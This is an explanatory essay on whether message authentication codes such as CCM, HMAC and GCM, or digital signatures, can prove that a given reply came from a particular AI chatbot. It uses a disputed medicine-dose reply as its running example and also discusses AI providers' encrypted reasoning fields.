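# Message authentication codes and digital signatures as proof of origin for AI-generated content

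## What it means to prove where an AI output came from

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short string of bits computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone who holds the same key can recompute the code to check whether a key holder made it and whether the message has changed. A digital signature serves a similar purpose but uses a pair of keys, one that the signer keeps private and one that the signer publishes. Both tools are decades old, but they matter to AI companies now because readers, editors and courts increasingly want to know whether a text, image or file came from a particular AI system. Evidence about where content came from and how people or machines made or changed it is called provenance.

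Suppose a user asks a company's chatbot how much of a common painkiller a small child can have, and the chatbot replies with a dangerous dose. The user sends the reply to a newspaper, but when the newspaper calls the company, it denies that its chatbot wrote it. The company is the issuer, the user is the recipient, and the newspaper is a third party, which holds no secret key and has no reason to take either side's word. A screenshot can't settle the dispute because anyone can edit one. The issuer may be lying, or the user may have added a zero to the dose. Now suppose the issuer had attached a tag to the reply when it sent it.

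### Four questions about the tag

The newspaper might want to know whether the reply has changed since somebody tagged it, and whether a key holder made the tag or a stranger made it up. If several people hold the key, it will want to know which of them made the tag. If it can answer these questions, it will want to know whether it can prove the result to readers or a judge who did not see the check.

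People tend to use the word "authentic" for three different claims: that a tag was made with a particular key, that a particular party made it, and that someone can prove this to others. If two parties share a key, a valid tag doesn't show which of them made it. Someone can also be quite certain who made a tag but unable to prove it to anyone else. This is roughly the user's position if the tag is a message authentication code (MAC), since the user could have made it with the same key.

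Provenance in the useful sense requires all four. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of ways to tell AI-generated media from camera recordings, describes the aim of provenance technology as conveying the source and history of digital content. "Source" means a particular party, so it isn't enough to know that some key holder was involved. The user, who saw the reply arrive, needs to know only that the text is intact and that the issuer tagged it. The newspaper and its readers also need proof that remains valid when it is passed along. Most people who care where an AI output came from are readers of some kind, so they need that proof too.

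Proving where an output came from does not require proving that it is true. Young and colleagues state that valid provenance data does not prove the content true, and that trust in it depends on how far one trusts the signer. In the painkiller case, the proof has to work for false content, because the newspaper's story is that the issuer's chatbot said something false. A tag also cannot establish by itself that a model wrote the text, since an employee with access to the key could tag a press release. The tag links some bytes to a key, and one has to rely on the issuer's word about how it uses the key.

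### The shared key

A MAC has three operations. To make a key, someone picks a long random string *k*. To tag a message *m*, a key holder computes *t* = Tag(*k*, *m*). To verify the tag, a key holder computes Verify(*k*, *m*, *t*), which outputs accept or reject. In the simplest design in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* (Boneh and Shoup, 2016), the tag is the output of a pseudorandom function applied to the key and the message. This is a keyed function whose outputs look like random bits to anyone without the key. The verifier recomputes the tag and checks that the two match. Wireless standards call the tag a message integrity code (MIC), and CCM, a common encryption method, attaches one to the data it encrypts.

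In this design, anyone who runs Tag with the same *k* and *m* gets the same *t*, because that person's identity is not an input.

### What counts as a forgery

Cryptographers define the security of a MAC with a game that favours the attacker. A referee picks a secret key *k*. The attacker submits as many messages *m*₁, *m*₂, … as it can, choosing each one after seeing the tags on the earlier ones, and the referee returns a correct tag for each. The attacker wins if it then produces a pair (*m*′, *t*′) that is not among those it received and that Verify(*k*, *m*′, *t*′) accepts. The MAC is secure if every efficient attacker wins with only negligible probability. Wu writes this condition in *Cryptographic Definitions* as Pr[Verify(*k*, *m*′, *t*′) = 1] = negl(λ), where λ is a parameter that sets the strength of the scheme.

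Boneh and Shoup give the example that a tag on a payment order for $100 must not help an attacker tag an order for $101. The same applies to a dose of 5 ml and a dose of 50 ml. Boneh and Shoup recommend tags of at least 128 bits, so that a blind guess has at most a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of success. An attacker who can submit guesses to a checker raises that chance by at most a factor of the number of guesses. With a 128-bit tag, a million guesses give the attacker at most about a one in 2¹⁰⁸ chance, provided the underlying function is secure.

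The game grew out of work on signatures. In *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988) objected that people called schemes secure without specifying the attack, and they ranked what an attacker might achieve, starting with the worst outcome. In a total break, the attacker computes the secret key. In universal forgery, the attacker finds another procedure that signs just as well. In selective forgery, the attacker signs a particular message chosen in advance. In existential forgery, the attacker gets a valid signature on at least one new message, even if it is gibberish. An issuer worries mostly about selective forgery, since a fake reply is damaging only if its content is meaningful. The standard test is stricter and requires a scheme to prevent existential forgery too.

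Goldwasser and colleagues defended letting the attacker choose the messages by pointing to the notary, who signs more or less whatever documents people bring in. A chatbot company that tags its outputs is in much the same position. Any customer can ask the chatbot to repeat a sentence word for word, and the company will then tag a sentence the customer wrote. A chosen-message attack therefore closely resembles ordinary use.

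Goldwasser and colleagues also do not count it as forgery when someone gets the real signer to sign a message and then shows the signature to others. A user who coaxes a chatbot into an outrageous reply and sends it to a newspaper with its tag has therefore forged nothing, because the system did produce the text. If the issuer needs to prove what the user asked, the tag has to cover the prompt as well as the reply.

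### The dispute that a shared key cannot settle

The game assumes an attacker without the key. In the painkiller case the two parties who accuse each other may both have it.

In *New Directions in Cryptography*, the article that introduced the digital signature, Diffie and Hellman (1976) started from the problem that the electronic authentication of their day protected against forgeries by outsiders but not against disputes between sender and receiver. They called this the threat of dispute and gave the example of a stockbroker. A dishonest broker might forge orders from clients to cover up unauthorised trades, or a client might place a real order, lose money on it, and deny having placed it. If broker and client share a key, either could have tagged the order, and the records look the same in both cases.

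Here the issuer takes the client's place and the user takes the broker's. The user receives the reply and its tag, runs Verify, and gets accept. The user knows that they did not make the tag, and only the issuer also has the key, so the issuer must have made it. That reasoning is sound, but the newspaper can't rely on it because it can't observe whether the user made the tag. The issuer may have tagged a dangerous reply and now be denying it, or the user may have written the reply and tagged it themselves. The 128-bit tag would be the same in both cases, so it gives the newspaper no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

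Giving the newspaper the key would not prove that the text came from the issuer. *Defining Digital Signatures*, a set of lecture slides by Katz, gives two reasons, with a judge as the third party. First, the judge cannot tell whether the key is the right one. A user could make up a key, tag any text with it, and present the text, tag and key together, and the tag would pass the check. Only the issuer can confirm which key it shared with the user, and the issuer is the one denying the claim. Second, even if the judge knew that the key was genuine, the user also had it and could have made the tag.

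Sharing keys among more people creates further problems. Katz gives the example of a software company sending a patch to its customers. If they all share one key with the company, any customer can tag a malicious patch and pass it to the others as official. If each customer has a separate key, the company has to compute a separate tag for each of them, and anyone without a key still cannot check the patch. When many users want to authenticate messages to one another, each pair needs its own key. Diffie and Hellman count (*n*² − *n*)/2 pairs for *n* users, or 499,500 for a thousand.

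One solution is for the issuer to keep the MAC key to itself. This rules out the user as a forger, but it also means that nobody outside the company can run the check. The newspaper then has to rely on the issuer's answer, even when the issuer's own honesty is in question.

### Key pairs and signatures

Diffie and Hellman wanted a digital equivalent of the signature on a paper contract, which anyone could check but only the signer could produce, so that not even the recipient could forge it. These requirements seem almost contradictory, because anyone can copy a digital signal perfectly, and a checker who knew the signature in advance could therefore produce it. The signature must be, in their phrase, "recognizable without being known".

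Diffie and Hellman proposed giving each user a private key and a public key, generated together so that nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The signer transforms the message with the private key. Anyone can then reverse the transformation with the public key and check whether the message comes back. The recipient keeps the signed version as proof. Diffie and Hellman had no practical example of such a pair and said that the problem was still largely open. The RSA system provided one a year later.

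They did report a partial solution, suggested to them by Leslie Lamport, that shows how someone can check a signature without being able to make one. It relies on a one-way function *f*, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Suppose the message is a single bit. The signer picks two random secrets, *x*₀ and *x*₁, and publishes *f*(*x*₀) and *f*(*x*₁). The signer then reveals *x*₀ to sign a 0 or *x*₁ to sign a 1. The checker applies *f* to the revealed secret and compares the result with the published value. A checker who has seen a signed 0 still does not know *x*₁, and so cannot change the 0 to a 1. Signing a message of *N* bits takes 2*N* secrets, and each set of secrets can be used for only one message.

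With secrets of about 100 bits, the method makes a message roughly a hundred times longer. Diffie and Hellman proposed compressing the message first and signing the result. Signature schemes still do this with a hash function, a public procedure *H* that turns a message of any length into a short digest. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest. A hash function for signing must be collision resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different messages with the same digest. Otherwise, an attacker could find a harmless text and a harmful one with the same digest, get the issuer to sign the harmless one, and attach the signature to the other. Boneh and Shoup prove that hashing adds no other risk, since an attacker's chance of breaking the combined scheme is at most the chance of breaking the signature on short messages plus the chance of finding a collision. A hash alone uses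 no secret, so a forger who changes a text can recompute the digest.

The modern definition of a digital signature scheme again has three operations. Key generation produces a public key *pk* and a private key *sk*. Signing computes σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*), and anyone with the public key can check the result with Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ). The security game is the same as for MACs, except that the attacker also gets *pk* and can test its guesses without help. Boneh and Shoup's basic definition is slightly weaker than their definition for MACs, because a second valid signature on a message the signer has already signed does not count as a forgery. This does not harm the newspaper, because the issuer did sign that message.

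If the reply in the painkiller case is signed, the user forwards it with the signature σ, and the newspaper fetches the issuer's public key and runs Verify. If Verify accepts, somebody with the private key signed those exact bytes, and neither the user nor the newspaper has that key. The newspaper can publish σ so that any reader can repeat the check. Cryptographers call this property non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. The current edition of NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US federal standard, describes a signature as evidence that the recipient can use to convince a third party.

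This proof depends on two conditions. First, the newspaper needs to be sure that the public key belongs to the issuer, which is why Diffie and Hellman insisted on protecting the public file of keys from tampering. Second, the issuer has to sign more than the reply itself. If it signs only the words "10 ml every four hours", the user can present a reply about an adult as one about a toddler. Diffie and Hellman advised protecting the date and time with the key to stop people from reusing old messages, and a chatbot's signature should also cover the question.

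| What the newspaper wants to know | MAC with a shared key | Digital signature |
|---|---|---|
| Has the content changed since somebody tagged it? | Key holders can tell | Anyone with the public key can tell |
| Did a key holder make the tag? | Key holders can tell | Anyone with the public key can tell |
| Which key holder? | Only a holder who shares the key with just one other party can tell | The one holder of the private key |
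| Can the checker prove it to someone else? | No | Yes, if they accept that the public key is the issuer's |

Whether the right-hand column is better depends on the use. A slide from MIT's *Foundations of Cryptography* course has a similar comparison, with a note that MACs do not provide non-repudiation and the bracketed question "is this a good thing or a bad thing?" Someone who has asked a chatbot about an illness may prefer that strangers be unable to verify a leaked copy of the conversation.

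Issuers have three main ways to show that an output is theirs. An issuer can keep a MAC key to itself and check its own tags when somebody asks. It can sign its outputs with a private key, as companies do under C2PA, an open standard for attaching signed provenance records to files. Or it can embed a keyed watermark in the content, such as a statistical pattern in the choice of words. The first two are hard to use on the painkiller reply because it is plain text. Young and colleagues point out that C2PA records can be attached to text only in file formats that have room for them, such as PDFs and Office documents. A user who copies the reply into an email to the newspaper will most likely not copy the signature with it.

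## What CCM's integrity code proves, and to whom

CCM encrypts a message and attaches a MAC to it, using the same key for both. Doug Whiting, Russ Housley and Niels Ferguson designed it for Wi-Fi. Rogaway and Wagner (2003) recount in *A Critique of CCM* that the Wi-Fi standards body had first picked OCB, a faster method that Rogaway had helped to design. Some members objected that users would have to license it, so the three wrote CCM to avoid the patents. CCM has since spread to other wireless and internet standards. It is a good test case for provenance because its public definition specifies every bit and it has a proof of security, so we can say fairly exactly what a valid MAC establishes.

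### How the issuer computes the tag

CCM stands for "Counter with CBC-MAC", after the two older techniques it combines. Whiting, Housley and Ferguson (2003) define it in the internet memo RFC 3610, *Counter with CBC-MAC (CCM)*. Dworkin (2004) specifies essentially the same method for US government agencies in SP 800-38C, *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*.

CCM is built on a block cipher, normally AES. The cipher, written E(*K*, X), turns a 16-byte block X into another 16-byte block under the key *K*, and the result looks random to anyone without *K*. CCM takes four inputs: the key, a nonce (a number the sender must never reuse with the same key), the message, and associated data, which CCM protects against changes but does not encrypt.

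Suppose the chatbot's reply is "Give 10 ml every four hours.", which is 28 bytes. The associated data, "model=demo-1 2026-12-05T09:30Z", is 30 bytes and gives the model and the time. The issuer chooses a 16-byte tag and a 13-byte nonce. CCM then arranges the nonce, associated data and reply in five 16-byte blocks.

| Block | Contents |
|---|---|
| B₀ | One byte of flags (121), the 13-byte nonce, the reply's length (28) in two bytes |
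| B₁ | The associated data's length (30) in two bytes, then "model=demo-1 2" |
| B₂ | "026-12-05T09:30Z" |
| B₃ | "Give 10 ml every" |
| B₄ | " four hours." and four zero bytes as padding |

The flags byte encodes the settings as one number. It is 64 if there is any associated data, plus 8 times a code for the tag length (7 for 16 bytes), plus a code for the size of the length field (1 for two bytes). Here that is 64 + 56 + 1 = 121. The nonce and the length field share the other 15 bytes of B₀. A two-byte length field is enough for any reply under 64 kilobytes. A ten-megabyte image needs a three-byte field, which leaves 12 bytes for the nonce.

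To make the tag, the issuer encrypts B₀ to get X₁ = E(*K*, B₀). It then combines each result with the next block and encrypts again, so Xᵢ₊₁ = E(*K*, Xᵢ ⊕ Bᵢ), a method called cipher block chaining (CBC). The symbol ⊕ means exclusive-or, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The last result, X₅, depends on every block. Changing "demo-1" to "demo-2" in B₁, for example, changes X₂ and every result after it. The issuer keeps the first 4 to 16 bytes of X₅, always an even number, as the tag T. This example keeps all 16.

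The length has to come first because a bare chain is insecure for messages of different lengths. Suppose an attacker has seen the bare chain's tag T on a one-block message *m*. The two-block message consisting of *m* and then *m* ⊕ T has the same tag, because the second step encrypts T ⊕ (*m* ⊕ T) = *m*, which gives T. This forgery fails in CCM because a longer message has a different B₀, which changes the whole chain.

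The issuer masks T before sending it. It builds a second set of blocks, A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, from the nonce and a counter that starts at zero, and encrypts them to get S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on. It hides the reply by combining it with S₁ and S₂, and hides the tag by combining it with S₀, sending U = T ⊕ S₀. In an example from Whiting and colleagues, T begins with the byte 2D (in base 16) and S₀ with 3A, so U begins with 17. They mask the tag so that an attacker learns nothing about the results of the chain and cannot look for collisions among them.

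The 44-byte output consists of the 28-byte encrypted reply and the 16-byte masked tag. The nonce and the associated data are sent with it unencrypted. The recipient's software computes the same S blocks and uses them to recover the reply and T. It then runs the chain again over the nonce, the associated data and the recovered reply, and compares the result with T. If they differ, it must discard the reply without showing any of it.

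CCM is awkward for a chatbot because the first block contains the reply's length, which the issuer must therefore know before it starts. The recipient's software also must not show any of the reply until it has checked all of it. Rogaway and Wagner criticised CCM for this, and Dworkin states that it is meant for packets, not streams. A company that sends replies word by word would have to cut them into pieces, each with its own nonce and tag, and number the pieces so that nobody can drop one unnoticed. The encryption is also unnecessary for text that the user means to publish. Dworkin allows an empty message, so the issuer can put the whole reply into the associated data and use CCM only for its tag.

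### What a stranger would have to guess

Suppose a stranger on the network wants the user to read "50 ml" instead of "10 ml". Encryption alone would not prevent this. In the usual encoding of text, the characters "1" and "5" differ in a single bit, and flipping a bit of the encrypted reply flips the same bit of the decrypted one. A stranger who knows where the dose appears can therefore change it without the key. The tag stops this because the altered reply needs a different T, which the stranger cannot compute without *K* to run the chain.

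The stranger can still guess a tag, but Dworkin puts the chance that a single guess passes at no more than 1 in 2ᵗ for a tag of *t* bits. In *Comments on SP 800-38B “The CMAC Mode for Authentication” and SP 800-38C* (2024), sent to NIST, Ericsson calculates that with a 64-bit tag, an attacker would need to send a billion packets a second for 300 years to have an even chance of one forgery. The same arithmetic gives the other two rows below.

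| Tag length | Chance that one guess passes | Time to an even chance at a billion guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 1 in 4.3 billion | 2 seconds |
| 64 bits | 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 300 years |
| 128 bits | 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 5 × 10²¹ years |

These times assume the recipient checks a billion tags a second, because a forger without the key can test a guess only by sending it to the recipient. Real systems check tags far more slowly, which is why 32-bit tags are common in radio links. Ericsson defends them for phone calls, where a packet carries about 20 milliseconds of sound and a listener would barely notice a forged one. But a single forged reply about a child's medicine could do serious harm. Whiting and colleagues recommend at least 8 bytes (64 bits) for most uses, and Dworkin forbids anything shorter without a careful analysis of the risk.

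Dworkin also gives a rule for choosing the tag length, based on how many failed checks the system will allow before it retires the key and what chance of ever accepting a fake is tolerable. The tag should have at least log₂(failures ÷ tolerable chance) bits, which is 64 bits for 2³² failures and a tolerable chance of 1 in 2³². Ericsson objects that retiring the key does little good, because the attacker can keep guessing against the next one, and that refusing further checks instead would let an attacker shut the service down by sending junk.

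A long tag also gives little protection if the receiver's software carelessly accepts shorter ones. Rogaway and Wagner imagine a sender that always attaches a 16-byte tag and a receiver that accepts any permitted length. An attacker can flip chosen bits in the encrypted message and try all 2³² possible 4-byte tags, one of which will succeed. They recommend fixing the tag length when the parties agree on the key.

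Jonsson (2002), in *On the Security of CTR + CBC-MAC*, proved an upper limit on the chance of forgery. His attacker may ask for encryptions of any messages it likes and make many attempts. The attacker's chance of success is at most

ε + *q*/2ᵗ + *s*²/2¹²⁸

where ε is an allowance for weaknesses in AES itself, *q* is the number of forgery attempts, and *s* is the number of times anyone has run the cipher in tagging or checking. The last term grows with use. If an issuer sends a billion replies under one key and each takes a thousand cipher operations, *s* is about 2⁴⁰ and the term is about 1 in 2⁴⁸. A 128-bit tag then has a much weaker guarantee than the table suggests, though still a very strong one. The specifications limit a key to 2⁶¹ operations in total, and at that ceiling the term reaches 1 in 64.

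Jonsson's formula is an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve, and he knew of no attack that comes close to it. He conjectured that CCM's protection against forgery is much better than he could prove. *On the Security of the CCM Encryption Mode* (Fouque, Martinet and colleagues, 2008) proves a stronger limit, but for a modified version that uses separate keys for the chain and the masking and replaces the cipher in the masking step. Either way, an issuer that changes its keys from time to time faces little risk of forgery by outsiders, provided that the attacker does not have the key and the issuer never uses a nonce twice.

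### Why the nonce must not repeat

If the issuer encrypts two replies with the same key and nonce, both use the same counter blocks A₀, A₁, A₂ and therefore the same S₀, S₁, S₂. An eavesdropper who takes the exclusive-or of the two encrypted replies cancels out the S blocks and gets the exclusive-or of the two plain texts. If the eavesdropper can guess one text, perhaps because it is a standard refusal, they can immediately compute the other. Whiting and colleagues warn that a single repetition "destroys the security properties of this mode".

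A repeated nonce damages secrecy immediately, but forgery takes more steps. Fouque and colleagues describe an attack on a system that picks nonces at random. The attacker collects tagged messages that all end in the same block until two of them share both a nonce and a masked tag. Both tags were masked with the same S₀, so the two chains must have produced the same result. Because the last blocks are also the same, the chains must already have met before that block. Replacing the last block of both messages with the same new block will therefore give them the same tag under that nonce. The attacker gets the issuer to tag the first message with a new ending, under the same nonce, and attaches that tag to the second message with the same ending, which the issuer never tagged.

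The attack needs roughly 2⁽ⁿ⁺ᵗ⁾ᐟ² + 2ⁿ messages for a nonce of *n* bits and a tag of *t* bits. With the shortest nonce (56 bits) and a 64-bit tag, that is about 2⁶⁰ messages of three blocks. Each message takes eight cipher operations, so the key would reach its limit of 2⁶¹ operations before the attack finished. Fouque and colleagues call their attack more theoretical than practical.

Two parties can easily avoid repeating a nonce by counting their messages, as long as they divide the numbers so they never use the same one. When three or more senders share a key, someone has to keep their numbers distinct, and Fouque and colleagues point out that a shared counter is hard to maintain across many participants. A chatbot company has this problem if thousands of its servers tag replies with one key. It can include a server number in each nonce and let each server keep its own count. This works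 until someone gives two servers the same number or restores a server from an old backup, which resets its counter to a value it has already used.

Choosing nonces at random removes the need to coordinate, but a nonce will eventually repeat. By the birthday paradox, a repeat becomes likely after about 2ⁿᐟ² messages for an n-bit nonce. For a 13-byte nonce that is about 2⁵², or 4.5 million billion. For a 7-byte nonce it is about 2²⁸, or 268 million, which a popular chatbot could reach quickly. Dworkin writes that the nonce "is not required to be random", probably meaning only that it may be predictable. Ericsson worries that developers read this as permission to pick it at random, and notes that PyCryptodome, a widely used Python library, does so by default with 11 bytes. Ericsson asks NIST to forbid the practice.

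An issuer can solve these problems by giving each conversation its own key, counting the messages within it, and using 16-byte tags. The user then has excellent reason to believe that the reply came from the issuer and that nobody changed it on the way.

### When the recipient shows the tag to a newspaper

According to Dworkin, a successful check establishes that the data "originated from a source with access to the key". There are two such sources, the issuer and the user.

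Any program that can check a CCM tag has everything it needs to produce one, because it checks the tag by computing it again. The user's software runs the same CBC-MAC chain over the same blocks as the issuer's software. It also runs AES in the same direction, since CCM uses only AES's forward operation, even to decrypt.

Suppose the issuer sent "Give 10 ml every four hours." The user changes the text of B₃ to "Give 50 ml every", runs the chain, masks the result with S₀, and obtains a valid 16-byte tag. The model name, time and nonce are all genuine, and the tag is identical to the one the issuer would have produced if its chatbot had said 50 ml.

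A likelihood ratio measures how much a reply with a tag that passes the check should change the newspaper's belief about the reply's origin. It compares how probable such a reply is under two explanations.

Pr(valid tag | the issuer wrote the reply) ÷ Pr(valid tag | the user wrote the reply) = 1 ÷ 1 = 1

The editor updates a belief by multiplying its odds by this ratio. If the editor initially thought the user was ten times as likely to be lying as telling the truth, the odds in the user's favour were 1 to 10, and they are still 1 to 10 after a successful check of the CCM tag.

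With a digital signature, the user can't produce a valid tag on a made-up reply without breaking the scheme or stealing the private key. Suppose the chance of breaking the scheme is 1 in 2⁶⁰ even after an enormous effort. If that were the only route, the ratio would be about 10¹⁸, and odds of 1 to 10 against the user would become about 10¹⁷ to 1 in the user's favour. Theft is much more likely in practice. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a dishonest user has the private key, the ratio falls to about 10,000 and the odds to 1,000 to 1, which would still persuade most editors.

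Details around the tag, such as the nonce, don't reveal who forged a message. If the issuer numbers its messages, its records will show what it sent under nonce 41, but the user who received message 41 can reuse that nonce for the altered reply. If the issuer then produces a log with "10 ml" under that nonce, the newspaper has two records with valid tags. It can conclude that somebody is lying, but not who, because the issuer could have made up its log as easily as the user could have made up the reply.

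A better objection is that most people don't know how to compute a CCM tag, and their keys are stored somewhere inside an app. If only one dishonest user in a hundred could forge a tag, a valid one would have a likelihood ratio of 100 and would be decent evidence. But that depends on users and apps, and it would change as soon as someone published a tool that finds the key and computes the tag. It also gives the least protection in the cases that matter most, where a well-funded person has a strong reason to fake a damaging reply.

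The newspaper is in a worse position than this comparison suggests because, as Katz says of a judge who is handed a key, it cannot tell whether the key was ever the issuer's. Whiting and colleagues print the key for their worked examples in RFC 3610, so every reader since 2003 has been able to produce valid tags under it. Ericsson adds that developers are known to rely on key commitment, a property that ties a tag to one particular key, in algorithms that lack it. Its example is CMAC, a standard MAC that uses a variant of CCM's chain.

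### Keys that a whole group shares

A recipient can tell who made a tag only if just two parties hold the key. If *n* parties hold it, a member who receives a valid tag and did not make it knows that one of the other *n* − 1 members did, but the tag gives no evidence about which one. To an outsider, any of the *n* members could have made the tag, and so could the person presenting it if that person may have invented the key.

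A Wi-Fi access point, the box that connects wireless devices to the network, shares a separate key with each device for private traffic and a group key with all of them for messages sent to everyone. Only the access point is supposed to send with the group key. But each device needs that key to decrypt and check group messages, and with CCM any device that can check a message can also create a valid one. In a café with one access point and 30 laptops, a valid group message received by one laptop could have come from the access point or any of the 29 other laptops.

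In July 2010 Md Sohail Ahmad, of the wireless security company AirTight, publicised a weakness in WPA2, the Wi-Fi security standard of the time. An authorised device can use the group key to send messages that other devices accept as coming from the access point. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researcher discovers WPA2 security vulnerability*, AirTight named it "Hole 196" after the page of the Wi-Fi standard on which the relevant line appears. The standard had already acknowledged the problem, stating that each device's separate key allows it to detect forged data and false sender addresses, but that group keys "do not have this property".

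The Wi-Fi Alliance (2010) replied that the attack relied on a long-known trick for misdirecting traffic on local networks, that it did not reveal any keys, and that only authorised users could carry it out. DeepSec's *Hole196 debunked?* made the more general point that any key shared by a group has this limitation. Both replies are fair for Wi-Fi, where encryption is mainly meant to keep outsiders out. But provenance requires knowing which authorised party sent the message, so for that purpose both replies amount to conceding the point.

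Zhou, Pu and colleagues (2026) found in *AirSnitch* that the problem persists under WPA3, the successor to WPA2. They studied client isolation, a feature that router makers added to stop devices on the same network from attacking one another. Even with isolation on, devices often all receive the same group key, so one device can still use it to send messages to another. All five recent home routers and both open-source router systems they tested were vulnerable to at least one of their attacks, which included abuse of the group key. One existing remedy is to give each device a different "group" key, but then the access point can no longer reach everyone with a single encrypted message, which was the reason for having a group key.

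An AI company would face the same choice if it tried to make CCM tags useful to outsiders by giving its key to newspapers, fact-checkers and social networks. Any organisation that could check the company's replies could also fake them, and a leak from any one organisation would let strangers do the same. If each of a hundred organisations independently had a 1% chance of leaking the key in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. After a leak, the company could plausibly disown any reply tagged with that key, including real ones. It could avoid this by keeping the only copy of the key and checking tags on request.

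### The same limit in HMAC and GCM

Other MACs have the same limitation, which is not a mistake in CCM's design. HMAC, probably the best-known alternative, builds its tag from a hash function instead of a block cipher. *JSON Web Signature (JWS)* (Jones, 2015), a standard for tagging small pieces of data that web services exchange, gives a worked example in which the receiver checks an HMAC by repeating the sender's computation with the same key and comparing the results. In the next example, the sender uses an RSA private key, which the receiver does not need. The standard calls both results "signatures" and distinguishes them by a short label in the data, HS256 or RS256. A company could therefore truthfully tell a newspaper that it "signs" its replies in this format while using an HMAC that the recipient could have made.

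GCM, which also encrypts with AES in counter mode, computes its tag by multiplying and adding blocks instead of chaining them through the cipher. As in CCM, the receiver recomputes the tag with the shared key. Repeating a nonce does more damage in GCM than in CCM, because an attacker who sees the repeat can often recover the secret value used to compute the tags and forge new ones. Encrypted web connections commonly use GCM, so a user's browser probably receives a valid MAC with every chatbot reply. Because the browser also holds the key, a recording of the connection is no better as proof than a CCM tag.

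A longer tag doesn't help either. Lengthening the tag from 128 to 256 bits reduces a stranger's chance of guessing it from 1 in 2¹²⁸ to 1 in 2²⁵⁶, but the recipient, who has the key, can still produce a valid tag every time.

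## When the issuer checks its own tags

An issuer that keeps its MAC key to itself can still let outsiders check whether a reply is genuine. It tags every reply it sends. Anyone can then submit a reply and its tag, and the issuer's software reports whether they match. The user in the painkiller case never has the key, which removes the main weakness of the CCM tag as evidence.

### The case for keeping the key

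HMAC is enough for this, because the issuer doesn't need to encrypt text that the user may want to publish. The tag should cover the question, the reply, the model's name and the time, and the issuer's software has to mark where each part ends. Suppose a user writes "What is the dose? Give 50 ml every hour." and the chatbot replies "Please see a doctor before giving any." If the software joins the two texts before tagging them, the user can claim that the question ended at the question mark and the reply began "Give 50 ml every hour." The joined text is the same either way, so the tag still matches. Putting the length of each part in front of it, as CCM does with the message, prevents this.

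The tag can be very short, because a forger can test guesses only by asking the service. A forger who sent 1,000 guesses a second for a year would have about a 1 in 585 million chance of hitting a valid 64-bit tag. Thirteen letters and digits can hold 64 bits, so the issuer could print the tag under each reply as a code that people can read out over the phone or type in from a screenshot. The text still has to arrive exactly as the chatbot wrote it, since one changed comma makes the check fail.

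The issuer could instead look the reply up in its logs, but companies delete logs, often because their customers insist on it. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days if they use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, while OpenAI is testing a way to serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data. If a newspaper hears about a dangerous reply six weeks later, there may be no log of it. A tag lets the user store the evidence, so the issuer needs to store only the key. An issuer that changed its key every month for ten years would have 120 keys of 32 bytes each, less than four kilobytes in total.

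Keeping the key also protects users' privacy, because the issuer can refuse to check a leaked conversation unless the account holder agrees. The issuer publishes nothing that a forger could study, and outsiders don't have to work out which public key belongs to the company.

### Encrypted reasoning that customers send back

AI companies already run something close to this system for their own purposes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Companies show customers at most a summary, partly to stop rivals from training models on the full version. But a model often needs its earlier reasoning for the next step of a task. One solution is to give the customer the reasoning in encrypted form and have the customer's software send it back. The company then needs to know that nobody has altered it.

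Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, describes a field called "signature" that holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When the customer sends it back, Anthropic's application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software uses its models, checks the field to verify that Claude produced the reasoning. OpenAI offers a similar field to customers who don't let OpenAI store their data. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025), its servers decrypt the reasoning in memory, use it for the next reply and then discard it. Google's *Thought Signatures* describes a version that is also encrypted and that customers must return exactly as they received it.

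None of the three companies names the algorithm in its documentation of these fields, and Anthropic's "signature" is probably not a public-key signature. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green describes a weekend of tests on the Anthropic and OpenAI fields. The API rejected the encrypted data if any of it was changed, as expected with a MAC, but he found no actual signature in Anthropic's field. The 12-byte nonces suggested GCM or a similar method that uses a single secret key. He guessed that OpenAI's version was Fernet, a public format that combines AES encryption with an HMAC.

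A newspaper can't verify a user's conversation with these fields by sending it back to the company's API and seeing whether it goes through. One reason is that Anthropic's field covers the model's reasoning, and the answer has no such field of its own. A user could change "10 ml" to "50 ml" in the answer and leave the reasoning alone.

According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API for newer Claude models also checks that everything before a block of reasoning, including earlier answers, has not changed since the model wrote the block. In a conversation with two questions, changing the dose in the first answer therefore invalidates the reasoning for the second. But a match doesn't show that Claude gave the first answer, because customers may include turns written by another company's model. A user could insert a made-up dose as the first answer, ask a follow-up question, and receive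 a genuine block of reasoning that passes the check with that dose in place.

Green also found that both companies' APIs accepted a block of reasoning from one account when he sent it from another. He concluded that each company probably used one key for all customers, so a successful check did not show which customer had originally received the block. Anthropic has since tied the reasoning of several new models to the account that received it. It says in a help-centre article, also titled *Preserved thinking*, that this keeps a leaked transcript from exposing the reasoning inside it and makes it harder to harvest reasoning for training other models. If a newspaper sent the user's block from its own account, the API would omit the block and answer without an error.

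Google's API has a different gap. Customers sometimes need to import conversations from other models, and these lack Google's field, so Google publishes two placeholder strings that make the API skip the check. A successful request is therefore not evidence that Google made the field in it. This is reasonable for a field meant to keep conversations running smoothly. A service that checked the origin of text for newspapers would need to tag the answer itself and return a yes or no.

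### Tagged messages between companies

Some AI companies also use MACs that the customer can check. A webhook is an automatic message from one company's server to another's, sent when something happens, such as a long task finishing. When a customer sets one up, OpenAI gives the customer a secret for checking that each message came from OpenAI. Each message has a tag labelled "v1". In the format OpenAI follows, "v1" means HMAC with SHA-256, while "v1a" means Ed25519, a public-key signature, according to Standard Webhooks (2025). The unofficial client library *async-openai 0.41.0* loads HMAC code to check OpenAI's messages.

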